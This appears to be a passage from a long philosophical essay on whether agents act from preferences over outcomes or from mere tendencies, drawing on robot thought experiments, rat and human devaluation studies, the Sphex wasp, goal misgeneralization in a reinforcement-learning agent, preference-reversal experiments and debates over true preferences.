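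Reference can succeed in some places and fail in others. In an ordinary room, a blue cell on the robot's grid corresponds to a solid blue object, and shooting usually gets rid of it. Although the grid is wrong about almost everything else, it tracks that pattern, so we can fairly say that the robot wants the blue objects gone. In the projector room the pattern breaks down. Nothing in the robot determines whether the hologram counts as something it wants gone, so we would be inventing any preference we attributed to it there. The defender of tendencies is right about this room: the robot fires at whatever registers as blue, and its utilities don't reveal any further aim.

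Some models are coarse without being false. When a small world meets Savage's condition, a preference over its outcomes is also a preference over actual ones. When it doesn't, the agent may act against the ranking it would have with a fuller model. It matters whether the fuller model uses values the agent already has. Jones already knew what a convertible was worth to him with and without a holiday, so he preferred the sedan ticket all along and was mistaken about it. The animal has no separate values for the two kinds of berry until it learns to tell them apart. We can say that it prefers grass to berries, but there may be no fact yet about whether it prefers grass to sweet berries. Elliott's limit on idealisation applies here, because learning the difference would change the animal's utilities.

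A defender of tendencies can object that this position applies only to agents with a model and a ranking. Alexander's robot has neither, and the frog may not either. The defender may also suspect that a preference stated in the terms of a false model is just a roundabout description of a program. But the grid robot's ranking explains more than why it shoots. Suppose we give it a pot of yellow paint, and its model predicts that one splash will change two blue cells. It ranks one remaining blue cell above two, so it will use the paint instead of the laser.

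## Whether behaviour changes when it stops serving the outcome

If the grid robot's model predicted that paint slides off blue cells, the robot would go back to its laser. Its actions depend on the outcomes it predicts for them, as one would expect of an agent with a preference over outcomes.

We can test whether an agent acts for the sake of an outcome by changing the situation so that the act no longer produces the outcome, or so that the outcome is no longer worth having. An agent that was acting for the outcome should stop or try something else, while an agent with only a tendency should carry on as long as the usual trigger is present. Both sides accept something like this test. Alexander used it in the projector room, and Kennaway used it when he said that people drop a lower goal once it stops serving a higher one.

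### Explaining a decision by what depends on it

One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* tried to turn the idea into a general method for finding out an agent's goals. Let O be some fact about the future. The way O depends on a decision is given by what O would be for each thing the agent might do. The commenter proposed that the decision is directed at O to the extent that this dependence explains it, and that the more it explains, the stronger the case that O is one of the agent's goals.

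Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. Mary needs to take an umbrella to stay dry on those 30 days, but not on the other 70.

| | Takes an umbrella when it will rain | Takes an umbrella when it won't |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | 27 days of 30 (90%) | 7 days of 70 (10%) |
| John | 27 days of 30 (90%) | 63 days of 70 (90%) |

We can explain Mary's habits if we know when an umbrella would help her stay dry. Knowing this doesn't explain John's habits, even though he stays just as dry. Perhaps he picks up whatever is hanging by the door. Alexander's robot is like John, since it fires at blue whether or not firing will get rid of any.

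The proposal also rules out treating the act itself as the agent's goal, which would easily turn every tendency into a goal. John's carrying an umbrella depends on whether he carries one, but this dependence is too trivial to explain anything, so the commenter concluded that an act can't be its own goal. For the same reason, "it wants to shoot at blue" would not describe a goal of the robot.

Discussing Wei Dai's grid robot, the commenter said that the agent's misconceptions don't matter, because the method is based on what actually depends on the decision. But if the misconceptions are serious enough, the actual dependence may explain little of what the agent does, and the method could miss a bounded agent's preferences. If Mary trusted a broken barometer, she would take her umbrella on the wrong days, and the method would provide no evidence that she wanted to stay dry. It seems better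 to ask whether the agent's decision fits its beliefs about what depends on that decision.

Another reader asked whether an outside observer could detect such a dependence, given that agents act on what they expect and the observer sees only what they do. The commenter pointed to a post on how to recover a dependence in an ideal case, where we can learn everything about it. The commenter later abandoned a draft meant to develop the idea, so it remains a sketch.

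### Rats that press for food they no longer want

Psychologists had been running a version of this test on rats for thirty years by then. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981), hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food and received another kind without pressing. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had pressed for, and the rest an aversion to the other food, by letting them eat it and then injecting them with lithium chloride to make them ill. Finally, the rats went back to the lever, which no longer delivered food.

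Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the free food. This happened in two experiments, one with the two foods on separate days and one with them alternating within each session. Both groups had been ill, so any general effect of illness on lever pressing would have applied to both. Later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong, so the difference must have come from whether the lever used to deliver the food they were now averse to.

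Withholding the food during the test matters even more. If each press had produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, the rat could have learned on the spot that pressing is unpleasant, and a simple tendency to press would have weakened too. With no pellets, the rat had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is nasty, and a tendency to press at the sight of the lever includes neither of them.

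In 1982 Adams reported that the result depends on how much training the rats have had. After the experimenters devalued the food, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less, while rats that had made 500 presses continued to press about as much as rats whose food was still good. The heavily trained rats had acquired the same aversion to the food, so they were working for something they would have refused to eat. Psychologists call behaviour like this habitual, and they call behaviour goal-directed when it changes with the value of its outcome. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that many later studies replicated Adams's finding.

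If these results are right, neither of the two main views is true of rats in general. A preference for food explains why a moderately trained rat presses the lever, but after a few hundred more presses, a tendency explains the same behaviour. Even moderately trained rats press a little for devalued food, which Dickinson later took as a sign that some habit is present from early on.

#### Why training makes a difference

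Dickinson argued in 1985 that rats form habits because they lose track of the connection between pressing the lever and getting food, not because repetition strengthens the link between the lever and the press. A rat that has settled into pressing at a high, steady rate no longer finds out what happens when it presses more or less. Training that hides the connection between pressing and food from the start should therefore produce habits quickly.

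Researchers can check this by varying the reward schedule. On a ratio schedule that gives one pellet for every ten presses, a rat that goes from 30 presses a minute to 60 raises its food from three pellets a minute to six. On an interval schedule that makes a pellet available every 30 seconds, the same rat gets two pellets a minute at either rate. Rats trained on interval schedules are indeed less sensitive to devaluation than rats trained on ratio schedules. Rats that can choose between two responses during training also tend to stay goal-directed, even after long training.

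*On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule. After 50 sessions, and again after at least 100, they pressed less if they had just drunk some alcohol. Some rats became more sensitive to this effect over time and others less. So heavy training doesn't always produce a habit. Dickinson's explanation suggests this is because, on a ratio schedule, a rat's rate of pressing continues to affect how much it gets.

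### The search for the same effect in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people behave like Adams's rats. Their participants learned to press one key for M&Ms and another for Fritos, with an abstract picture on a screen showing which snack they could earn. Sixteen people trained for one day and fifteen for three. They then ate as much as they could of one of the snacks and went back to the keys for a test that gave no snacks. The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group pressed for it as much as before.

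De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people by long training. The last two attempts closely copied Tricomi's experiment.

| Experiment | People | Task | Shortest and longest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 2 and 33 trials per signal |
| 1B | 72 | Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 4 and 96 trials per signal |
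| 2 | 43 | Press keys to win coins worth points | 32 and 160 trials per signal |
| 3A | 64 | Press keys for M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 and 8,600 presses |
| 3B | 51 | Press keys for M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 and 11,400 presses |

In the first experiment, a light on the left of the screen warned of a shock to the left wrist, which the participant could prevent by pressing the left pedal in time. The right side worked the same way. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that no more shocks would come on that side. Responses to the now harmless warning fell by 74%, and responses to the other by only 2%. Longer training did not significantly change this pattern. In the second experiment, the people with the most training seemed, if anything, more sensitive to the change than those with half as much.

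Experiment 3B added a second test that left little time to think, showing each picture for only 0.8 seconds. Participants had to press only for the snack they still wanted. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed 22 or 23 times on average for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other, however long they had trained. Those who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to". An act can apparently come to feel more automatic and still depend on whether the person wants the outcome.

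People may still form habits, since three days may be too short for one to develop. A diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new habit takes 66 days to form on average. A field experiment also found some evidence of habits in ordinary life. People who said they habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the strength of their habit didn't predict how much stale popcorn they ate in a meeting room. They could presumably taste that it was stale in both places, so the cinema seems to have triggered the eating.

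A person may persist in the test because the habit is strong or because they are poor at using what they know about outcomes. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder have done worse than others on such tests. But in one study, their failures were related to how well they knew which response led to which outcome, not to how well they knew which response went with which signal. This suggests that they had trouble with goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

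#### Full participants who still wanted the snack

Two more attempts to repeat Tricomi's result, a multi-laboratory study by Eva Pool and colleagues and a brain-scanning study by Rani Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training. But in both studies, most participants hardly changed their behaviour after eating one of the snacks, even after little training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits within a day, so further training cannot show an effect.

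Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. They didn't have to eat their winnings on the spot, and someone who is full of M&Ms at noon may want more by evening. They might also have pressed because they were bored, or because they thought a higher score was better. If any of these explanations is right, they were acting for the sake of an outcome, though perhaps not the one the experimenters had in mind.

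The new study used gold bars and diamonds, which earned participants real money. After training, a message warned them that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 people, 71 clearly changed what they did, and most of the other 36 adjusted a little. Those 36 included 24 of the 55 people who trained for one day but only 12 of the 52 who trained for three. The group that trained longer was therefore more goal-directed, the reverse of what Tricomi found, perhaps because it understood the task better.

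Those who adjusted least also tended to rate the costly item as more pleasant. The size of the adjustment had a correlation of 0.32 with the gap between the two ratings. When Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the two earlier datasets, they found weaker correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 with the change in how much people liked the snacks. These correlations are modest and leave much of the persistence unexplained, but they undermine the claim that everyone who kept pressing did so out of habit.

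The way the earlier studies sorted people into groups was also faulty. Their measure subtracts the change in pressing for the devalued item from the change for the other one. Consider two people who stop pressing for the devalued item altogether, one of whom had been pressing each key three times a second and the other only 0.2 times:

Fast presser: (3 − 3) − (0 − 3) = 3

Slow presser: (0.2 − 0.2) − (0 − 0.2) = 0.2

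The slow presser scores near zero and so appears to act from habit, even though their response to the change was as complete as possible. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found people like this in their data.

Better evidence for human habits comes from experiments that limit how long people have to prepare a response. In one, by Robert Hardwick and colleagues, participants learned which of four responses went with each of four signals, and practised for either one session or four days. The experimenters then changed the correct response for two of the signals. People who had practised for longer gave the old response more often when they had very little time to prepare, but this difference disappeared when they had slightly more time.

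This result fits a compromise between the two views better than it fits either one. Practice had strengthened a tendency, but people overrode it when they had time. Bounded agents are often short of time, so habits may guide more of what they do on a busy day than in a quiet laboratory.

### The wasp at her burrow

The best-known animal in this debate is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, and goes in to inspect the burrow before pulling the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times and she had inspected the burrow every time. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example of behaviour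 that looks thoughtful until someone interferes with it.

In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote back to its origin and found that the evidence had always been ambiguous. Fabre had tried the same thing on another colony, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later studies, which continued until 1985, also had mixed results. These wasps don't normally repeat the routine endlessly, but writers on the mind kept telling the story as if they did.

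Even the forty inspections would be weak evidence of a mere tendency. Moving the cricket doesn't obviously make an inspection pointless, because something might have entered the burrow while the wasp was outside. If an inspection takes 1 unit of effort and an undetected parasite would do as much harm as losing 100 units, looking again is worthwhile whenever the chance of a parasite is above 1%. The wasp probably doesn't calculate this. But to test whether she inspects to keep the burrow safe, one would have to change whether inspecting helps to do so.

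### A coin at the end of the level

A machine can fail the test while still acting competently. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. The agent ran and jumped through computer-generated levels and was rewarded for touching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged monsters, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end.

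The coin was visible and easy to reach, so a preference for coins doesn't explain the agent's behaviour. The agent may still have preferred a different outcome, reaching the end of the level, and adjusted its jumps to the obstacles to get there. Or it may have had only a tendency to move right and jump when something was in the way. Moving the coin can't distinguish these possibilities, because running right still leads to the end of the level. One would have to move the end itself, for example to the top of a ladder on the left. An agent that fails the test for one outcome may pass it for another.

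In training, touching the coin and reaching the end had always gone together, much as "third from the left" and "next to the right end" did in de Blanc's corridor. Agents ignored the coin much less often when a small share of their training levels had it in a random place.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

The coin agent learned one task, but an agent that can reach many different goals, including ones that take several steps, is much harder to describe as a bundle of tendencies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, because an agent can respond to the world directly. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must have such a representation, at least in a certain kind of environment.

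The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and reach. Each action's possible results have fixed probabilities. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the spanner, then return", or a choice between such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)p, where p is the best possible agent's probability of achieving that goal and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate.

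We can work out approximately what such an agent's actions lead to from how it responds to different goals. In a simplified version of the procedure, a lever sometimes delivers food, and the agent must commit in advance to one of two goals for its next 100 presses, getting food at most k times or getting it more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If its choice switches when k is about 70, the chance of food on each press must be about 0.7. We learned this from the agent's choices alone, so the information was in the agent.

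For an event with true probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 and can handle goals of up to 11 steps, the error in its model for an event with P = 0.5 is at most √(0.5 / 9), or about 0.24. With goals of up to 101 steps, the error is at most √(0.5 / 90), or about 0.07. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 must handle goals of up to 901 steps to reach the same bound. So even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals at that failure rate. It may still be ignorant of very rare events, which make little difference to its success.

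Richens and colleagues also prove that their result does not hold for an agent that only has to get the next step right. Even if such an agent chooses the better of two levers, an observer cannot infer from its choices how likely either lever is to work. The result therefore does not apply to thermostats or Alexander's robot, and it probably does not apply to a heavily trained rat pressing its lever.

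The theorem is good evidence against the idea that a very flexible agent could have only tendencies. But it doesn't show that the agent has preferences of its own, because the goals in the proof are supplied from outside. Similarly, a taxi driver who can reach any address in the city must know the streets, but we can't infer from this where the driver would like to go. Richens and colleagues don't assume that the agent ranks outcomes consistently, or at all. The proof also shows only that the model can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, so a defender of tendencies could accept it and still deny that the agent ever consults a model when it acts.

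### When the agent doesn't notice the change

A bounded agent can have preferences over outcomes and still fail the test because it hasn't learned that an outcome is now worth less to it. In one set of experiments, experimenters trained hungry rats to press for food pellets, then tested them when they were well fed. The rats pressed as much as before, apparently from habit, but rats that had previously eaten the pellets while well fed pressed less. The first group still cared about outcomes but had never found out that these pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach.

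A memory failure can also make a preference look like a habit. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning (2000)* describes rats with damage to a part of the brain involved in taste. They learned to press levers normally, but eating their fill of one food afterwards had less effect than usual on how much they pressed for it. This happened only when the test was run without food. It is what one would expect if the rats could no longer remember what the food was now worth to them but could still tell by tasting it. A researcher who looked only at the test without food might wrongly conclude that the damage had replaced a preference with a habit.

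The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose an agent with a preference changes its behaviour with probability 0.9 if it notices that the act has stopped working, and with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. An agent with only a tendency changes with probability 0.1 in either case. If we know that the agent noticed and it carries on regardless, the odds in favour of a tendency are multiplied by

0.9 / 0.1 = 9

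Now suppose there was only a 0.2 chance that it would notice. An agent with a preference would then change its behaviour with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and carry on with probability 0.74. If the agent carries on, the odds are multiplied by only

0.9 / 0.74 ≈ 1.2

which is hardly evidence at all. The grid robot in the projector room is in this position, because its model has no way of representing that the blue comes from the grey box.

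It isn't always obvious what counts as noticing that a behaviour has stopped serving an outcome. Someone who moved house last week may drive to the old address while thinking about work. She knows she has moved, but this doesn't affect her driving until she sees the wrong front door. She then turns round, which is good evidence that she wanted to get home all along. To judge whether an agent wants an outcome, we need to know whether the information has reached whatever controls the behaviour, and whether the behaviour then changes.

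Alexander's robot still shoots at the hologram after someone has taught its side module exactly how holograms work. This failure counts against its having a preference for less blue, even though the module doesn't control the laser and the program that does has received none of this information. That program has no place for information about what firing leads to, so nothing anyone could teach the robot would change how it fires unless the program itself were replaced. In contrast, the experimenters could change how the well-fed rat pressed by letting it eat a pellet. The grid robot behaves identically to Alexander's robot in the same room, but its behaviour there counts very little against its having a preference.

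The side module might pass the test that the rest of the machine fails, because it understands the projector. It would pass if someone gave it control of the laser and it aimed at the grey box. Hardwick's participants also knew the right response while their hands were giving the old one, but they needed only a fraction of a second more to act on what they knew.

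## How much inconsistency a preference can survive

Each signal in Hardwick's experiment had a correct response, so a hurried participant who gave the old response had clearly made a mistake. In other experiments, people give conflicting answers to questions that have no correct answer. Slovic and Lichtenstein, who argue that people construct their preferences as they go, had found such a conflict decades earlier.

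### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. One pair looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0.99 to win $4 | 0.01 to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 0.33 to win $16 | 0.67 to lose $2 | $3.94 |

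Participants first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone with a single ranking of the bets should put the higher price on the bet they chose. But most people who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal.

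| Experiment | People | Prices | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling, real bets | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 people reversed every time they had chosen the safer bet. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4, and the choices they later reversed averaged about 3, as high as the rest, so they weren't simply indifferent between the bets.

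Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern either. Suppose that people truly prefer the safer bet with some probability p, whether they are choosing or pricing, and that they sometimes give the wrong answer by accident. Let a be the share of cases in which the safer bet comes out ahead both times, and d the share in which the riskier one does. Let b be the share of reversals after choosing the safer bet, and c the share of reversals the other way. The error rates then cancel out, which leaves

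p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, a was 0.085, b was 0.425, c was 0.031 and d was 0.459:

(0.085 × 0.459 − 0.425 × 0.031) / (0.544 − 0.456) ≈ 0.29

But p(1 − p) is at most 0.25, when p is ½, so no value of p fits the data. Random error may still contribute to reversals. Collins and James (2015) attribute them to randomness in people's choices together with the difference between choosing and pricing.

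Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk. For the safer bet above, they hardly need to reduce it. For the riskier one, they should reduce it by about three quarters, from $16 to $4, but they usually reduce it too little. In the first experiment, the average selling price of the riskier bets was $3.56 above their average value, while the safer bets sold for 7 cents below theirs.

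The second experiment supports this explanation. Its 49 pairs of bets varied in how much people could win or lose. When the riskier bet had the larger loss, people chose the safer bet 73% of the time, but when the safer bet had the larger loss, they chose it only 34% of the time. The losses had no such effect on prices. The ratio between the two prizes had a 0.55 correlation with how many people priced the riskier bet higher, but almost none with how many chose the safer one. If people had used a single ranking to choose and price the bets, a feature that made them less likely to choose a bet should also have lowered its price.

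#### Money and practice

In the third experiment, participants still chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, even when they played the bets on a roulette wheel for up to $8. Critics had wondered whether people would take more care with real money at stake. Participants chose and priced everything three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the last round.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversal had no importance for economics. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they found that people reversed after 56% of their choices of the safer bet when nothing was at stake, and after 70% when they were playing for money. Later work has questioned whether money made reversals more common, since the answer depends on how one measures them, but money clearly didn't eliminate them. Lichtenstein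 and Slovic also repeated their experiment with gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports that these gamblers reversed too, even on bets that lost money on average.

Practice in a market makes more difference. James Cox and Grether had people price bets by bidding in auctions, with immediate feedback. Reversals appeared in the first auction, but after five rounds most bids agreed with the bidders' choices. Plott has suggested that people discover their preferences through this sort of experience. Someone who thinks people have only tendencies could reply that the auction taught them to bid differently, and that consistent answers after training don't show that they had a ranking beforehand.

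These experiments are strong evidence that people don't have a complete ranking of bets before anyone asks for one. They aren't evidence against simpler preferences, since presumably every participant preferred a larger prize to a smaller one and a better chance to a worse one. Participants' answers conflicted over how much larger a prize must be to make up for a lower chance of winning it, and the experimenters had picked pairs of bets where this was hard to judge. Someone who reverses their preference between two bets worth $4 each may be consistent when one bet is worth $4 and the other $1.

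### Scoring consistency

Economists often measure how far someone's choices are from fitting any ranking by watching them spend a budget at different prices. Suppose Priya has £24 to spend on fruit on each of two days. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and she buys 4 apples and 10 pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 9 apples and 6 pears.

| | Cost of 4 apples and 10 pears | Cost of 9 apples and 6 pears |
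|---|---|---|
| Monday | £24 (bought) | £21 |
| Tuesday | £18 | £24 (bought) |

On Monday Priya could have bought Tuesday's basket and had £3 left for more fruit, so she seems to prefer Monday's. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket with £6 to spare, so she seems to prefer Tuesday's. If she prefers more fruit to less, no utility function fits both purchases.

But Monday's evidence is fairly weak, because the basket Priya rejected cost 21/24 = 0.875 of what she spent. If we overlook the eighth of her budget she may have wasted, we can ignore Monday, and Tuesday's purchase alone contradicts nothing. Her consistency score is therefore 0.875. A shopper who never contradicts herself scores 1. The economist Sydney Afriat devised this score, and he also proved that every finite set of purchases without such contradictions has a utility function that fits it.

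In 2014 Syngjoo Choi and colleagues reported scores for 1,182 Dutch adults. Each person divided 25 budgets between two accounts, knowing that only one would pay out and that each had an equal chance. The average score was 0.88, close to Priya's. Scores varied a great deal, and a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth, even after the researchers allowed for differences such as income and education. So the score probably measures something about how well people make decisions outside the laboratory. A defender of preferences can take it as a measure of how skilfully people pursue what they want.

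The trouble with this reading is that a simple tendency can get a perfect score. Someone who always puts the whole budget into the left-hand account will never choose inconsistently, because a utility function that counts only the money in that account fits everything they do. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so this person often gives up a larger prize for an equally likely smaller one. A high score shows that some ranking fits the choices, but that ranking may have nothing to do with why the person made them.

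Language models raise the same difficulty. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues gave budget problems to one of OpenAI's GPT models. It scored higher for consistency than their human subjects, but its scores depended on the wording of the problems. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked a range of models to choose between pairs of written outcomes, and fitted a utility to each outcome while allowing for some randomness in the answers. The utilities fitted the answers of more capable models better, and those models were less likely to choose in circles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models improve.

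Their method asks each question in both orders and combines the answers, so a model that always picks whichever outcome comes first counts as indifferent between the two. That is reasonable if the model relies on order only when it has no preference, but it would be misleading if order strongly influenced the answers and the effects happened to cancel out. The method also forces the model to name one outcome even when it would otherwise call them equally good. The consistency of the larger models is still a real finding, because arbitrary answers to hundreds of questions would be very unlikely to fit a single ranking. But the finding covers only what the models answer, and Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants were also fairly consistent when they were only setting prices.

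### A rational agent inside the person

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes that hide a person's true preferences. On this view, we could try to reconstruct those preferences by working out what the person would have chosen without the mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach rests on a picture of human beings that no psychological evidence supports.

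Daniel Kahneman and colleagues asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked whether they would sell it for those same sums. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with money, but the typical chooser valued the mug at $3.12 and the typical seller valued it at $7.12. People seem to feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. It is hard to see why this should change what a mug is worth, but that doesn't tell us whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

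The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler define a person's true preferences as the ones they would act on if they had complete information, paid full attention, and had unlimited mental ability and self-control. Infante and colleagues reply that this splits the person into an inner agent, which reasons faultlessly and knows what it wants, and an outer shell of ordinary psychology, which the agent must act through and which distorts its decisions. Sunstein and Thaler explain the shell in detail but not how the inner agent reaches its consistent preferences.

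Infante and colleagues doubt that the inner agent can be found in slow, deliberate thinking, which some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. The automatic processes evolved first, and deliberate thinking seems to have developed to support them, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a full set of preferences by itself.

#### Correcting an answer about gambles

The difficulty is clearest when someone tries to carry out a correction. Savage himself gave conflicting answers to a problem that the economist Maurice Allais had devised, which involves two choices between gambles:

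| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Like many people, Savage preferred 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. If we give "nothing" a utility of 0, the first preference implies

U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000)

and therefore

0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

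The left side is the expected utility of gamble 3 and the right side is that of gamble 4, so by his own theory Savage should have preferred 3 to 4.

Savage rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that, within each pair, 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever gamble he took. He set those aside and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He wouldn't, so he switched from gamble 4 to gamble 3 and said that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that he had added a third choice to the first two and decided to trust it. Nothing is wrong with that, but another way of reflecting might have led him to keep gamble 4 and give up gamble 1.

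Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed calculating such corrections. They imagined a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient who had earlier given conflicting answers to a survey about risky treatments. The doctor first fits a model to those answers in which the patient gives some probabilities too much weight. In this model, the step from 99% to certainty matters more than the step from 10% to 11%, which would explain answers like Savage's. The doctor then replaces the distorted weights with the true probabilities and calculates what the patient "really" prefers.

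Infante and colleagues object that people in Allais's situation choose as if they had false beliefs about the probabilities, but don't actually have them. The experimenter has just told them the probabilities, and they could repeat them if asked. The doctor might still use the calculation to tidy up the survey, much as an economist who needs one address for each worker might pick one for somebody with two homes, but that wouldn't mean the worker had lived only there.

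#### What is left when the limits are gone

Infante and colleagues consider whether a perfect reasoner would have consistent preferences, even if we can't work out what they are. Their example is a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes whichever of cream cake or fruit is at the front of the counter, and will even pay slightly more for it. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory containing every published fact.

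SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. This settles which he should prefer only if there is a correct exchange rate between pleasure and health, and nobody has shown that there is. If there isn't, he finishes reasoning without ranking the two. He still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by taking it. A ranking he made up because we required rational agents to rank everything would tell us nothing about what Joe had wanted.

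This is a problem for explanations that give Joe a goal and limits on how well he can pursue it. Shallow Green would still play to win without its limits, but SuperReasoner, who is Joe without his limits, has no more of a preference between cake and fruit than Joe did. However, Joe is imaginary, and the argument establishes only that people could be like him. Someone who takes the cake from the front because they never noticed the fruit at the back is quite different from Joe, and cafeterias surely have many such customers.

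### Three defences of true preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose work Infante and colleagues had criticised, defends the idea of a true preference without accepting the inner agent. In his view, Jill prefers x to y if she ranks x above y after considering everything she thinks bears on their value. Her preference is thus a judgement, and she can get it wrong. Hausman thinks people's preferences are often a good guide to what is good for them, but he doesn't think satisfying a preference is automatically good for the person.

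In a comment on the criticism, he supposes that Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can then say that Joe would prefer fruit if his judgement were not at fault. We know this from ordinary facts about Joe, without having to imagine anyone inside him weighing up the options.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply by adding detail to the story. Their Joe cares about his health and his looks, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that it is sometimes right to be spontaneous rather than stick to resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. When he is hungry in the cafeteria, he thinks the cake is worth it, and if he had brought too little money and had to eat fruit, he would have regretted that. Hausman has to treat Joe's judgment at the mirror as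 the authoritative one. If we asked Joe which mood represents his true self, his answer could depend on whether we asked him at the mirror or at the counter.

This is a good reply to Hausman's example, but it depends on Joe regretting the cake about as often as the fruit. If he regretted the cake nearly every day and the fruit hardly ever, his regrets would be evidence of what he cares about most. They would form a pattern with a few exceptions, which is the kind of evidence Dennett allows for any preference.

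*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) draws on another answer, from the philosopher Lukas Beck (2023). Beck says that we can define true preferences without mentioning any process of reasoning. Joe's true preferences are those he would have if his beliefs, intentions and preferences were consistent with one another but otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires eating fruit, and intends to have cake, we can make him consistent by changing the last intention.

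This avoids the inner agent, since it makes no claim about what happens in Joe's head. But we could also make him consistent by dropping his intention to stay healthy, which is also a single change. Beck accepts that there may be several equally close versions of Joe, and proposes to choose between them using outside evidence about what is good for people, such as that they usually do better when healthy. This may be a sensible way to find out what would benefit Joe, but using it to find out what he prefers amounts to admitting that his own attitudes don't determine his preference.

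Fumagalli defends informed preferences, the ones people can form from accurate information and careful judgement about their actual circumstances. They don't have to be perfectly informed or perfectly consistent, so an ordinary person can have them. He relies partly on the economist Douglas Bernheim, who counts one option as better for someone than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person's choices between the two vary with irrelevant circumstances, Bernheim doesn't rank the options unless he can show that some of the choices were mistakes.

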